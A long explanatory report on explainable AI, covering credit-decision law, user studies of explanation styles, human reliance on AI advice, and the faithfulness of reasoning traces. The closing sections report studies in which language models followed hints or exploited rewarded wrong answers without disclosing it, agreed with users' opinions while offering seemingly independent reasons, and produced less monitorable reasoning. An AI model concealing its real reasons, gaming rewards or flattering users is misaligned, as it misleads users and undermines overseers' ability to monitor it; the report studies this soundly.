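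The most extreme case so far came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Hindustan Times reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. But the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which is too long for anyone to read, like the 1.5 million lines behind a forced win in chess.

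Mathematicians generally don't regard this as enough. Terence Tao argued in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that pursuing it blindly now harms the subject. AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI companies, lists deep human understanding among its main concerns. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group described OpenAI's October release as the start of a process, because people still need time to fit the results into what they already know. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), a summit of 32 mathematicians recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice. So a machine check can replace an explanation as a safeguard, but someone who wants to learn still needs the explanation.

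Lucie's bank can't get the same assurance. A statement in Lean defines exactly what counts as correct, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a borrower creditworthy or a patient safe to send home. A machine check of the hospital robot's route would have found no error, and the robot would still have skidded. Checking a result can replace understanding it only where people have correctly described both the goal and the relevant facts.

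### What the law requires

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's rules, an American lender that refused Lucie credit would have to give her the specific principal reasons. It could not just tell her that her score was too low, which the rules expressly treat as insufficient. Lenders usually comply by listing up to four factors, such as card balances that are too high relative to their limits.

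European law is more general and has caused more argument. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only a non-binding recital mentions an explanation of the particular decision, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to one.

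The EU's Court of Justice largely answered them on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

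The bank in Cappelen and Dever's story would fail this standard, since it offers Lucie only a diagram and a chance to watch the arithmetic. A counterfactual explanation could pass. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude a justification that had no part in the calculation. However, the judgment doesn't bind British courts, and Parliament replaced the British version of Article 22 in 2025.

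The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most credit scoring of individuals. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Providers owe this duty to Lucie's bank rather than to Lucie. Article 86 gives Lucie herself a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply even if a person made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

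Both articles were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to keep its original date. But it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which the amendments also appear to have postponed, so a customer in Lucie's position probably can't count on it before December 2027. Until then, Article 15 of the GDPR is her safer choice.

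## Which kinds of explanation help people predict a system?

European law entitles Lucie to an explanation she can understand, but the bank largely chooses its form. It could list what counted for and against her, give her a rule, show her similar customers or tell her what would have changed her score. Researchers compare these styles by showing people one kind of explanation and asking them to predict a system's outputs or work out how to change them. Most of these experiments use systems with at most about a dozen inputs, so the results may not apply to SmartCredit, which has 100,000.

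### Answering "why" and "why not"

In one of the first large comparisons of explanations, *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) tested over 200 people on a small decision tree. The tree used three readings from a wearable device, such as heart rate, to judge whether the wearer was exercising. Participants saw examples of its decisions and then answered questions about how it worked. Some saw only the examples, while others also saw answers to one kind of question, such as why the system had given its output or why it hadn't given the other output.

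People who saw "why" answers understood the system better than people who saw no explanations, and they trusted it more. People who saw "why not" answers had a weaker understanding of the reasoning, though they still performed adequately. This difference is odd on Miller's account, because a system with two outputs has only one possible foil, so both groups had an answer to the same question. The wording probably made the difference. A "why" answer lists conditions the case met, while a "why not" answer lists conditions it would have had to meet for the other output, which a reader has to invert to explain what happened.

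A good explanation of one decision may not help people predict the next. *Evaluating XAI* compared rules with examples of past advice. People who saw rules were better at identifying the factor that had decided a particular piece of advice, but neither rules nor examples taught people to predict the system. Many participants also found the examples too coarse to be useful.

### How much should an explanation include?

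Designers often keep explanations short to avoid overwhelming people. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) tested this practice on a music recommender. The study distinguished two ways to shorten an explanation: describing a simpler system than the real one, which reduces soundness ("nothing but the truth"), and leaving out parts of the system, which reduces completeness ("the whole truth").

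The recommender was fairly complicated. It found the 15 listeners whose tastes were closest to the participant's, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by artists those listeners played. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, with one of four sets of paper explanations:

- The fullest set showed some of the real trees, all 15 listeners, the system's certainty and a flow chart of the whole process.
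- A middling set showed one tree that imitated the 100, ten of the listeners and the certainty, but no flow chart.
- A sound but incomplete set showed some of the real trees and only five listeners.
- A complete but unsound set had the flow chart and all 15 listeners, but explained each song with a single feature, such as its tempo.

In Kulesza and colleagues' study, people given the fullest set of explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding, while most of those given the middling set scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the middling set to work best and the fullest to be too much. People whose explanations gave only one feature per song found them more demanding and lost trust in them.

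With about four people per set, one or two quick learners could have produced this pattern. The score was the number of correct statements about the system minus the number of incorrect ones, and didn't test prediction. This scoring favours the fullest set, because the others either told people less about the real system or described a simpler one. The experiment is better evidence that people can cope with a long explanation than that they need one.

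Longer explanations slow people down when they have to calculate with them. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, gave people sets of if-then rules about imaginary aliens and varied how complicated the rules were. Complexity slowed people most when the rules introduced new concepts they had to keep track of. It affected accuracy much less than speed.

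Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a clearer advantage for short models. Across several experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear regression, a simple model that here used either two features or eight. Only some of them could see its weights. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best.

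But people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing a serious mistake. The model's estimate for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high, and people who saw only the estimate corrected it more than people who also saw the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's strange layout, and the difference disappeared when the researchers pointed out that the flat was unusual. So people who can predict a model may still not notice when it is wrong.

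### Weights against rules

For tables of data, the two most common styles are weights and rules. Hase and Bansal compared both with three alternatives in their 2020 experiment. The five methods were:

- LIME, which gives each feature a weight.
- Anchors, which gives an if-then rule that almost guarantees the output.
- Prototypes, which compare the case with typical training examples.
- A decision-boundary method, which shows step by step how to change the input until the output flips.
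- A combination of the other four.

Hase and Bansal had about 30 students predict the outputs of two small neural networks, one for film reviews and one for census records, before and after seeing explanations. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine. Prototypes raised accuracy by about ten points when students predicted the output for a changed input. No other method clearly helped. Hase and Bansal made about 20 such comparisons, so one result might look significant by chance.

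Other experiments have had conflicting results about which style is better. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, cite one in which rules helped people predict more precisely with less effort, and a large one in which people found decision trees easier to follow than logistic regression. They suspected that the results depended on the data and on how people used the explanations, so they studied both.

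The researchers trained two small neural networks, each with six inputs. One judged the quality of wines from measurements such as alcohol and acidity, and was right 85% of the time. The other judged whether mushrooms were edible, and was right 78% of the time. The explanations came from separate, simpler models of each network, either a weighted sum of the inputs or a decision tree. These simpler models matched the network's answer in 90% of the test cases.

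In the first study, 24 students thought aloud as they used the explanations. One student traced a wine through the tree like this: its alcohol was 13, above the threshold of 11; its "vinegar taint" was below 0.56; and its sulphates were 0.77, above 0.5; so the network should call it Type 2. (Rawshan and colleagues hid the real labels so that nobody could rely on what they knew about wine.)

The second study had 340 participants, who saw weights, rules or a random mixture of the two. In 40 trials, they predicted the network's output and then learned the right answer. In another 40, they tried to flip the output by changing one input. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others. (The paper gives the total as 27,600 trials, slightly more than 340 people doing 80 each.)

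For predictions, where guessing would score 50%, the results depended on both the data and whether people could see the explanation:

- On wine, people who had learned from weights scored 72.3% with the explanation hidden, compared with 63.9% for rules. With the explanation visible, there was no clear difference.
- On mushrooms, rules were better with the explanation visible, at 78.7% compared with 65.6% for weights.
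- Hiding the rules lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine and from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms. Hiding the weights made no significant difference.

The choice between weights and rules therefore depends on more than whether the task involves wine or mushrooms. If Lucie can keep the bank's letter in front of her, a rule may help her at least as much as a list of weights. If she has to remember the explanation when she next thinks about borrowing, weights may be better. Rawshan and colleagues think rules did well on mushrooms because the inputs there affect the output less linearly, and a weighted sum describes such effects badly. But the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller, so the experiment can't separate the two reasons.

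Complexity made no significant difference. Some participants saw a two-level tree or three weights, and others saw a three-level tree or six weights. These are all short explanations, so the result doesn't show that people could cope with 60 weights.

People did much worse when they had to flip the output. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. On mushrooms, the styles did not differ significantly. Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to reason backwards from a desired output to an input that would produce it. The scores also aren't directly comparable with prediction scores, because someone who doesn't understand the network can still predict half its outputs by tossing a coin.

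Errors in the explanation may have caused some of these failures. Suppose the tree puts the alcohol threshold at 11, but for a particular wine the network doesn't change its answer until 11.4. Someone who raises the alcohol from 10 to 11.1 has understood the tree and still fails. People who saw rules tended to make smaller changes, and in Rawshan and colleagues' computer simulation of the task, larger changes succeeded more often. A tree that matches the network on 90% of ordinary cases can still put the boundary in the wrong place, and success at this task depends on knowing where the boundary is.

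The study has two other limits. Every participant saw an explanation, so it compares weights with rules but doesn't show how much either improves on no explanation. Rawshan and colleagues also excluded another 300 people who failed questions about the interface and explanations. The results therefore describe people who could already read a table of weights or a decision tree, and many of the bank's customers may not be able to.

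### How people use weights and rules

Rawshan and colleagues identified seven strategies in the think-aloud study. Some students predicted from weights by doing rough multiplication and addition, while others ignored the exact numbers and considered which inputs were high and the direction of each input's effect. Students with rules followed the tree from top to bottom.

Students used the other four strategies to flip the output. One student worked backwards from the weights. The total was 290 and each unit of height added 90, so lowering the height by slightly more than 3.2 should bring the total below zero. Others did something similar without calculating the exact change. Students with rules moved an input across one of the tree's thresholds. Some students repeated a change they had made earlier.

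Rawshan and colleagues then built a program called CoXAM that simulates a person using these strategies. It gives each strategy a value:

$$V = P(\text{correct}) - \gamma\,T$$

Here $P(\text{correct})$ is the chance that the strategy gives the right answer, $T$ is the time it takes in seconds, and $\gamma$ is how much the person minds each second spent. Suppose judging by weights is right 75% of the time and takes 11 seconds, while following a tree is right 72% of the time and takes 9. If $\gamma$ is 0.02, the weights score 0.75 − 0.22 = 0.53 and the tree scores 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54, so this person would use the tree although it is less accurate. CoXAM made this kind of choice for wine when both styles of explanation were available.

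The program also simulates memory. It recalls a fact more easily if it has used the fact often and recently. To follow a tree from memory, it has to recall an input, its threshold and the next branch, then do the same at the next level. Someone who recalls each item correctly nine times in ten will get six in a row right only 53% of the time. Forgetting one of six weights does less damage, because the other five may still give the right answer. This would explain why hiding the rules hurt people's predictions and hiding the weights didn't.

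CoXAM also suggests that a list of weights might be more useful if it came with different instructions for different data. On wine data, simulated readers who judged by direction were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 48.1% for those who did rough arithmetic. On mushroom data, arithmetic was better, at 62.7% compared with 52.8%. The program also estimates that people who saw rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of their attempts to flip the output, a strategy that was quick but the least accurate.

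These figures come from a simulation, since nobody observed which strategies the 340 participants used. CoXAM's average accuracy in each condition was close to theirs, usually within about two percentage points for predictions and five and a half for flipping the output. But Rawshan and colleagues had first adjusted the program to fit each participant's answers, so a close match is to be expected. Forecasting how new people will do with a new kind of explanation would be a harder test. For now, Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses, then testing them on real people.

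### Counterfactuals: one point or a range?

Counterfactual explanations could satisfy the EU's Court of Justice, but experiments disagree about whether they help people understand a system.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide whether to approve loans. Most of them received advice from an AI, a random forest of 100 decision trees that used 11 facts about each applicant, which made it too complex to follow by hand. Some participants saw no explanation of the advice. Others saw SHAP scores, a rule, three similar applicants, or three counterfactuals, which were altered versions of the application with the changes highlighted.

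People rated the counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than the SHAP scores. They also rated the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy as harder to understand than people who saw that information without any explanation did. But these were ratings, and Cau and Spano never asked anyone to predict the AI, so the study doesn't show that counterfactuals lowered actual understanding.

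An explanation can apparently be unpleasant to read without making people's decisions worse. Participants who saw counterfactuals seemed to make slightly more accurate decisions (p = 0.015), although this missed Cau and Spano's stricter threshold of 0.01. When the AI was right, these participants were also more likely to agree with it and found the task easier.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared single counterfactuals with ranges. The 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from another random forest, which used ten features. A single counterfactual might be that the AI would have predicted €50,000 less if the living area had been 95 square metres, while a range might give the same result for any area between 90 and 100 square metres. Other participants saw SHAP scores or no explanation.

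In the first 20 trials, people saw the AI's prediction and estimated the true price. Those who saw ranges made smaller errors than those who saw no explanation, by roughly a sixth of a standard deviation (p < 0.05). Single counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and SHAP scores (p = 0.163) also reduced errors somewhat, but not significantly. The differences among the three styles weren't significant either, so Röber and colleagues go too far in concluding that ranges are clearly superior.

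The next 20 trials tested how well people could estimate the AI's prediction from the facts about a house alone. None of the explanations made a significant difference. So ranges helped people estimate a price when they could see the AI's answer, but didn't help them learn how the AI worked.

A possible reason is that ranges made people stick more closely to the AI's estimate. In a later set of trials, people who had seen ranges were more likely to let the AI choose the price for them, and the AI generally made smaller errors than they did. Relying on the AI would therefore improve their estimates even if they understood it no better. The explanations also taught only half of what people needed, since every counterfactual described a fall in price, never a rise.

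Röber and colleagues list several earlier experiments in which single counterfactuals improved people's performance and several in which they didn't. Mixed results are to be expected because each counterfactual covers only one change, and a person needs many of them to predict a system with ten inputs.

### Feeling that you understand

People often believe that an explanation has helped them when it hasn't. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, students' ratings of explanations didn't predict how much those explanations helped. In Baer and colleagues' study of wavy lines, many people given explanations that pointed to the wrong place still felt they understood the AI. An explanation can also help people who rate it as hard to understand, as the counterfactuals did for participants in the loan study.

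A study that collects only ratings can't detect these mistakes. In November 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel reported on explanations of charts produced by SHAP, LIME and other methods (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*). Such charts can be hard to read. One common type uses position and colour to show how much each feature matters, in which direction, and for how many cases. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked at each chart and explained it in plain English.

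The 128 participants rated the charts with and without the added text. On five-point scales, the text raised their sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. A rise of 0.35 is equivalent to about one rating in three moving up a step. The gain appeared in all seven decision scenarios, which came from different fields, and was largest for people who had seen the fewest such charts before. These ratings are good evidence that people like having the text.

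Truss and colleagues measured what they call "perceived" understanding. The gain they found isn't evidence that people understood the AI better, because nobody had to predict an output or say how to change one. Some of the gain might also have come from having any fluent paragraph beside the chart, since the study compared the explanations with no text rather than with text that explained nothing. Their analysis suggests that people trusted the AI more because they felt they understood it better, so the extra trust was misplaced if that feeling was mistaken.

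A test in which people predict the AI's output with and without the text would be easy to add. Some earlier prediction tests had disappointing results. For example, reward bars and saliency maps for a game agent improved people's descriptions of the agent but not their predictions of its behaviour.

The table gives the task for which each style has the best evidence so far. "Moderate" means that a controlled experiment with at least 100 people found an advantage for that style on that task.

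| Style | Task it suits | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Why" answers | Learning how a very simple system decides | Moderate, but from a system with three inputs |
| "Why not" answers | Explaining why a particular alternative didn't happen | Weak: people understood less than with "why" answers |
| Weights and attributions | Predicting outputs from tables of data, especially from memory | Moderate, but SHAP scores didn't help people predict house prices |
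| Rules | Predicting outputs with the rule in view, or finding the deciding factor | Moderate, but people forget rules easily |
| Examples and prototypes | Predicting the effect of a changed input | Weak: one small gain, and no gain in another study |
| Single counterfactuals | Checking one particular change | Conflicting on whether they improve understanding |
| Counterfactual ranges | Estimating the right answer with the AI's answer in view | Moderate, but from one study, with no gain in predicting the AI |
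| Fuller, more truthful descriptions | Describing how a complicated system works | Weak: 17 people and no prediction test |
| Text added to charts | Making people feel that they understand | Moderate for ratings, none for tested understanding |

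## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Suppose a loan officer at Lucie's bank sees SmartCredit's recommendation before making the final decision. He has to judge whether to follow it in this case, not predict what the system will recommend. An explanation that helps with prediction may not help with that judgement, as the experiments on flat prices showed.

### Trust and reliance

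Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something a person does. The officer might distrust SmartCredit and still follow it because he has 60 files to clear by five o'clock. Each recommendation can end in one of four ways:

| | The officer accepts it | The officer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

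*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured these outcomes. Under the definition it adopts, people rely on advice appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. An officer who accepts all advice never underrelies, but he doesn't meet this definition because he accepts wrong advice too.

A person's overall accuracy can hide this failure. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $a$ the share of right recommendations that the officer accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong ones that he accepts. If he can only approve or refuse, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right decision, so his accuracy is

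$$pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

With $p = 0.8$, $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.5$, he is right 66% of the time. Suppose an explanation makes him more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, so that $a$ and $b$ both rise by 0.1. His accuracy goes up to 72%, although he is no better at telling good advice from bad, and he would have reached 80% by accepting everything. If only half of the recommendations were right, the same explanation would leave his accuracy at 60%. Researchers therefore need to measure $a$ and $b$ separately.

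Researchers learn even less from asking people how much they trust a system. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies, mainly of systems that don't generate text, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Explainability therefore accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). A stronger link wouldn't necessarily be better, because more trust helps the loan officer only if he trusts the right recommendations.

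### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

Early experiments often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI would have done better without the person. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI by itself was right 87% of the time.

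The group, which included Weld, tested whether explanations could help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This is easiest when the two are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, so the group picked cases on which the AI was roughly as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were favourable, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or argued for an answer to the logic question.

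On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. But explanations didn't help significantly more than showing only the AI's confidence. They often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Poor explanations can't be the whole reason, since human experts wrote some of them.

Bansal and colleagues also tested showing people evidence against the AI's verdict. In a pilot with 150 people, some saw highlighted words supporting both possible verdicts on a beer. This made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but they were less accurate overall than people who saw only words supporting the AI's verdict. The researchers then designed an explanation that included words for the other verdict only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

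A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mostly from decision tasks, such as classifying images, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination usually did better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to the combined performance.

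This average covers very different tasks and explanations, so some explanations may still work. Even among studies designed to improve reliance, Raees and Papangelis found that seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Twenty of their 22 studies used novices, who may have had little knowledge of their own to check the AI's advice against.

### The effort of checking

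One possible reason for these results is that people don't think hard about explanations. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think harder, using designs they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants chose substitutes for ingredients in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One group had to choose before seeing the suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request.

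People in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. But they liked the designs less, and the designs that reduced overreliance most tended to be the least popular. The benefit was also larger for people who say they enjoy thinking hard, who needed it less. A bank could require its loan officers to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, but a company that required this of its customers could lose them.

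Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, so overreliance isn't simply a weakness of human thinking. Suppose a right answer earns 50p and the AI is wrong one time in five. Someone who could always catch and correct its mistakes would gain an average of 10p per question by checking. If checking takes a minute and she values a minute at 15p, she will accept the AI's answer. If an explanation cuts the time to 20 seconds, which she values at 5p, checking is worth doing.

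In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In harder mazes, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when it gave explanations than when it gave only answers. They accepted more wrong answers when the explanations were harder to follow, and fewer when the bonus for correct answers was bigger. In the last experiment, people gave up some of their pay to get an AI whose explanations were easier to follow. The mazes were an artificial task, but the results show that people who ignore one explanation may use another.

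People do ignore explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. To test attention, one explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. They had little reason to read that explanation, because the AI agreed with every participant's first choice in that case. Across the study, people spent a little over half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it didn't.

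Skipping the explanations didn't obviously hurt these participants' accuracy. It rose from 65.5% to 72.3% once they saw the suggestions, and those who decided within two seconds were right at least as often as those who took more than 20. But the AI was right in 11 of 15 cases (73%), so participants did about as well as they would have by accepting every suggestion. A bank that employs a loan officer to catch SmartCredit's mistakes needs the officer to do better than that.

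### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and highlights a path, anyone can trace the path and see whether it runs into a wall. Most decisions can't be checked this way. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes a solution quick to check even if it was slow to find. Suppose someone asks whether three colours are enough for a map with 30 regions if neighbouring regions must differ. There are $3^{30}$, or about 206 trillion, ways to colour the map. But a person can check a given colouring by looking at each border once, which means 60 checks if the map has 60 borders.

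An AI that provides certificates can be useful even if it is less accurate than the person using it. Suppose the AI solves 60% of mazes and the person solves 70%. If she checks each path, keeps the correct ones and solves the rest herself, she will get the AI's 60% plus 70% of the remaining 40%, or 88% in total. This assumes that the mazes the AI fails aren't especially hard for her. Trust alone could not achieve this, since accepting every path would give her 60%.

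Feature attributions don't work like this. If the loan officer learns that Lucie's late payments lowered her score by 80 points, he still can't tell whether she would repay. Fok and Weld think such explanations tend to mislead in one of two ways. If the reasons match what the officer already believed, they reassure him, and if they don't, he can usually explain the difference away. Sometimes he will notice that the system relied on something absurd and rightly ignore its advice, but a wrong answer can also come with sensible reasons.

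To support their argument, they sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier studies:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Number of tasks | Did people and AI together do better than either alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes, in all five |
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation |

The pattern is very consistent, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known, and some of the classifications are debatable. They put the law school questions from the study by Bansal and colleagues among those whose explanations didn't allow verification. But everything needed to answer such a question is on the page, and a careful reader can check a good argument for one option. If the explanations did allow verification, the experiment counts against their theory, unless people found checking the argument as much work as answering the question.

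That exception matters because the maze experiments show that an explanation must make checking easier than solving the problem afresh. In an easy maze, people can find the exit themselves and gain little from a highlighted path. The effect of the bonus suggests that people also need a reason to check. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance by changing when people saw the advice, without making any answer easier to verify, so verification isn't the only protection against wrong advice. This doesn't contradict Fok and Weld, whose claim is about a person and an AI together doing better than either would alone.

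Some answers are also easier to verify than their opposites. A valid path proves that a maze has an exit, but proving that it has none means ruling out every path. Similarly, in chess, refuting a move is much easier than proving that it wins.

For many important decisions, no explanation could verify the answer. Whether Lucie would repay her mortgage, for example, depends on what happens over the next 25 years. The officer can check parts of the case, such as whether the late payments in her file are really hers, and he can use an explanation that mentions them to decide what to check. Checking would catch errors in the data, but not errors in what SmartCredit infers from the data.

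Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to people who make decisions with an AI's advice. A highlighted path is just as good if the AI found the exit by a completely different method. They limit this claim to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system. The claim also doesn't apply to Lucie, who has a right to know what the bank counted against her even if the decision was correct.

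### What a reasoning trace leaves out

The difference between a faithful explanation and a useful one is especially important for large language models because they produce explanations so easily. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent and understandable) and utility (whether it helps them do what they want to do). An explanation can be highly plausible without being faithful or useful.

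Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace is partly a record of how the model reached its answer, because each new word depends on what the model has already written. A mistake in an early line can therefore lead to a wrong answer. But the answer also depends on the question and on calculations, involving billions of weights, that the trace doesn't show. Something in the question can affect the answer directly without being mentioned in the trace. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct answers, and a trace that leaves out the real reason for an answer can earn the same reward as one that states it.

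*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced their answer. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the model typically argued for the hinted answer as if it had worked it out itself.

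The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Planted hints are unusual, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the problem in ordinary questions. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a reasonable-sounding argument each time. The model must have made at least one of those arguments to fit an answer that came from something else, such as a leaning towards "yes". The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote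 a reasoning trace.

The results of the two studies are compatible. When a model gets the answer from a hint, it doesn't need to work anything out, so the trace contributes little to the answer. On a long calculation, the model may need to write down the steps to reach the answer, and the trace is then more likely to include what the answer depended on. The 25% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of all traces are false.

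These were models from 2025, and newer ones aren't necessarily more open. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that it is harder to tell from the trace what the model is doing. Users often don't see the trace. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries instead. A summary is one step further from the model's calculation than the trace is.

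If the trace contains a valid proof, someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right doesn't need to know how the model found it. But suppose a student asks a model to assess her essay's argument and says she thinks it is sound. The model may agree because she said so, then list several reasons that look independent of her opinion. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists this tendency to agree with users, along with fluent and confident language, among the features of language models that encourage overreliance. The student would discount the reasons if she knew the model's verdict came from her own opinion, but the trace may not show this.

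### Judging answers from traces and arguments

Palod and colleagues tested whether traces help people spot wrong answers. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam and recruited people who had finished secondary school. These participants could follow some of the reasoning but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, of which four were right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

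| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Answer and a summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% |
| Answer and the full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

The share of wrong answers rejected follows from the other two columns. Half of the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. For the full trace, the share of wrong answers rejected is therefore 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8%. The paper's direct count differs slightly, at 46% for both the answer alone and the trace, and 53% for the two-sided arguments.

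Palod and colleagues' figures for traces don't support their conclusion that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about the same number of wrong ones. Their accuracy matched that of the group with two-sided arguments. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 41.9% with traces and 47.3% with the answer alone. It was lowest with two-sided arguments, at 40.9%, but all four kinds of explanation had lower false trust than the answer alone.

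The groups were also too small to reliably detect a difference as small as that between rejecting 53% and 45% of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues found no significant difference between traces and two-sided arguments in how many wrong answers people accepted (p = 0.139). A study would need about 600 judgements of wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. At four judgements per person, that is roughly 150 people per group instead of 25.

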